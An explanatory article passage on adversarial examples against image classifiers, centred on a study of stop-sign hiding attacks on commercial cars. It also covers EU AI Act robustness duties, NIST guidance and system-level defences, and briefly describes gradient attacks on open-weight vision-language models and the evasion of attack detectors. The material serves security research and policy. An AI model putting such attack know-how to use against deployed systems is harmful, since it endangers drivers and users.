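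Researchers drove cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on an empty parking roof on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination of car, sign, attack and public detector. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations with an attack, the attack failed in all three runs for 28 and succeeded in all three for the other two. The attacks therefore succeeded in six of 90 runs, or 6.67%, compared with the average transfer rate of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

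Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that could read both stop and speed limit signs, but no attack hid the speed limit sign from it. One of the two successful attacks had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, so this product was easier to fool than the research models had been. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models. The 2022 attack, whose creators had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on all four cars.

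Three failed runs are too few to rule out a fairly high success rate. Wang and colleagues say they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all its runs had the same outcome, but an exact binomial calculation still works. An attack that succeeds 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. In defense of using so few runs, the researchers say that each one gives the attack many chances as the car approaches, and that the light would have changed if they had done more.

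They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes all five candidate brands, though they tested only four, and assumes that one model represents a whole brand. If the untested brand was Toyota, the share falls to about 19%.

### Cars that remember a sign

One likely reason for the failures is how the cars store what they detect. Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every trial. Ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within three seconds.

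To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might notice the sign. Suppose there are five such moments, and the attack has an independent 50% chance at each. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Most earlier papers averaged the success rate over video frames, which would give 50% for both attacks.

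Wang and colleagues used a similar calculation to predict how well the three hiding attacks would work against a system with a memory. They printed the attacked stop signs, measured them outdoors, and tested them on six research detectors. The table compares the predictions with the results on the cars.

| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Average transfer rate per frame, measured again | Predicted rate against a system with memory | Successful runs on the cars |
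|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 3 of 30 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 3 of 30 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 30 |

The predictions are much closer to the results on the cars than the per-frame rates are. Memory also lowers the attack's predicted success when the attacker knows the detector's weights. In that case, the 2018 attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its predicted success against a system with memory was 6.6%.

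However, memory can't explain every result. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, so something else must have protected that car, perhaps a detector too different from the public ones for the attacks to transfer. The only car that any attack fooled did have a memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

The researchers didn't test false signs on the cars, although their calculation suggests that these are the greater danger. For the false stop sign in the 2019 paper, they predict success rates of 64.2% for a transfer attack and 87.6% when the attacker knows the detector. The low 6.67% rate therefore applies to the kind of attack these cars were best able to resist.

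### Products that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models now handle users' pictures in many products. The attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision in 2025, and on CLIP in 2026, used models with public weights. A product built on the same weights probably has the same weakness, because an attacker can download the weights and compute the gradient. If the product resizes or compresses pictures first, that may weaken the attack, so testing the model alone doesn't give the product's exact failure rate.

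If a company keeps its weights private, an attacker has to rely on transfer or repeated queries. The car study suggests that transfer rates between research models are a poor guide to the danger. They greatly overestimated it for most of the cars and greatly underestimated it for one attack on one car.

### What offenders do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

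They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing website detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades that could still get past the detector.

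Skilled people may not need an algorithm. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort.

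More recent work repeats the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. These detectors examine network traffic, not images.

### What an empty record can show

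The lack of recorded incidents is some evidence that adversarial images had not caused frequent, conspicuous harm by early 2023. It also fits the economic argument that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove it without using a neural network or a printed pattern.

A victim may mistake an adversarial example for an ordinary error and not report it. If only one attack in 100 led to a report, there would still be about a 5% chance of no reports after 300 attacks. Companies may also keep incidents to themselves.

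The phishing data have a similar gap. They included only pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any page it confidently accepted as safe. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples often produce confident mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

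Even a complete record would only describe what attackers had chosen to do so far. The stop-sign weakness in one of Wang's four cars existed whether or not any attacker had used it. If attackers avoid computed changes because simpler tricks take less effort, blocking those tricks could make computed changes worthwhile.

Researchers disagree about what developers should test for. Biggio told Communications of the ACM that attacks with full access to a network are useful for finding the worst case, and that he expects systems to be safer against attackers who know less. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common. Both views can be right, since a manufacturer with a fixed budget may be right to deal with the common attacks first, but it shouldn't describe the product as robust against expert attackers.

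### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in biometrics, education and employment. *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which may involve backup systems and fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Protection must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples.

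The article therefore requires reasonable measures rather than a system with no blind spots. A duty to respond to attacks would make little sense if lawmakers expected prevention always to work. The article also sets no maximum failure rate. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, but the article doesn't say they must state its accuracy under attack. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, so more definite figures may come later.

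Bastounis and colleagues quote the sentence in Article 15 that demands resilience against outsiders, and object that the evidence shows resilience is elusive. Their objection would be very strong if that sentence stood alone, since nobody could certify a large image classifier against every possible alteration. The sentences after it make the duty achievable but vaguer, so two developers could disagree about which measures are appropriate for the same camera. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes legal tests for deciding what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art protection.

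A developer also has to deal with failures that nobody intended. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data a system receives. Article 15 of the Act covers both, in separate paragraphs. Robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to the other. The adversarially trained network, for example, did badly on low-contrast pictures.

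None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The duties for stand-alone systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that certain EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

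### American guidance and European aviation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a guide to attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines common terms, describes ways to reduce the harm from attacks, and outlines the limitations of widely used defences. One section covers theoretical limits on robustness. The guide is voluntary and does not require systems to be free of blind spots or to meet a particular failure rate. It also does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

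Vassilev and colleagues are more worried about physical attacks than Apruzzese and colleagues are. They write that attacks under real-world conditions have steadily grown in sophistication and impact. Their examples include cars steering into oncoming lanes, misread stop signs, and people whose glasses caused a system to misidentify them. Researchers staged these attacks to show that they were possible, so the examples don't tell us how often real attackers attempt them.

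European aviation law keeps its own system of approval. The 2026 amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. When the authorities write detailed rules for AI systems that serve as safety components, they must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. These requirements call for suitable measures rather than perfection, and the new paragraph sets no failure rate.

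Aviation's target for critical systems is one failure in a billion hours, a rate that testing alone can't confirm. An image classifier in such a system would need other evidence as well, or a design in which its mistakes can't cause a catastrophe on their own.

### Measures around the classifier

A developer who can't remove a classifier's blind spots can try to stop its errors from causing harm. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems.

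One option is to compare several sensors. The US defence research programme that Draper managed tested systems that check whether their sensors agree with one another and with what is known about the world. If an attack fools a camera 40% of the time and a second sensor 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, it fools both only 4% of the time. But an attacker can try to make them fail together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes physical attacks on systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner. Most manufacturers don't seem to use a second source for reading road signs. Wang and colleagues found 13 car brands that offer sign reading, and the websites and manuals for 12 of them mentioned only a camera.

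Facebook's spam filter runs several kinds of checks in sequence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe early layers that block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and a final layer that uses deep learning to handle the few remaining cases. The filter also delays its result, so an attacker can't easily tell which change worked. This should hinder methods like Square Attack, which depend on seeing the result of each submission. The talk gives no figures for how many attacks the filter stops.

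Restricting the conditions in which a system operates can remove some failures completely. Bak and Tran found no path to a collision when they limited the speed of an aircraft using the rounded collision-avoidance networks. A car manufacturer could switch off sign recognition in fog or darkness. That would help with natural errors but much less with attacks, since the successful attacks on the stop sign took place in bright sunshine at walking pace.

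Monitoring passes doubtful cases to a person. The phishing detector sent experts about 300 pages a day, which is manageable for a security company, but a moving car can't wait for an expert's review. Monitoring also depends on detecting the doubtful cases, and Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detectors they tested. Explanations generated for the network's answers don't solve this problem. Hava Siegelmann, who started the defence research programme, told Communications of the ACM that explainable AI is "the easiest thing to trick".

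In a car that only displays the road signs it detects, the driver can catch mistakes, because a person can still read a stop sign that the car has missed. This works only if the driver is watching the road and not relying on the display. It works less well in a car that brakes or changes speed by itself, because the driver has to notice the mistake and correct it in time.

In Wang's calculation, the cars' memory cut the average transfer success rate of the three hiding attacks from 39.1% to 12.6%, but it also made false signs more effective. A designer could require two separate detections before the car stores a sign. In the example with five moments and a 50% chance of detection at each, a false sign would then succeed 81% of the time instead of 97%, but a hiding attack would succeed 19% of the time instead of 3%. Requiring more detections would make false signs succeed less often and hiding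 attacks more often, so the designer has to decide whether a missed stop sign or a false one is more dangerous.
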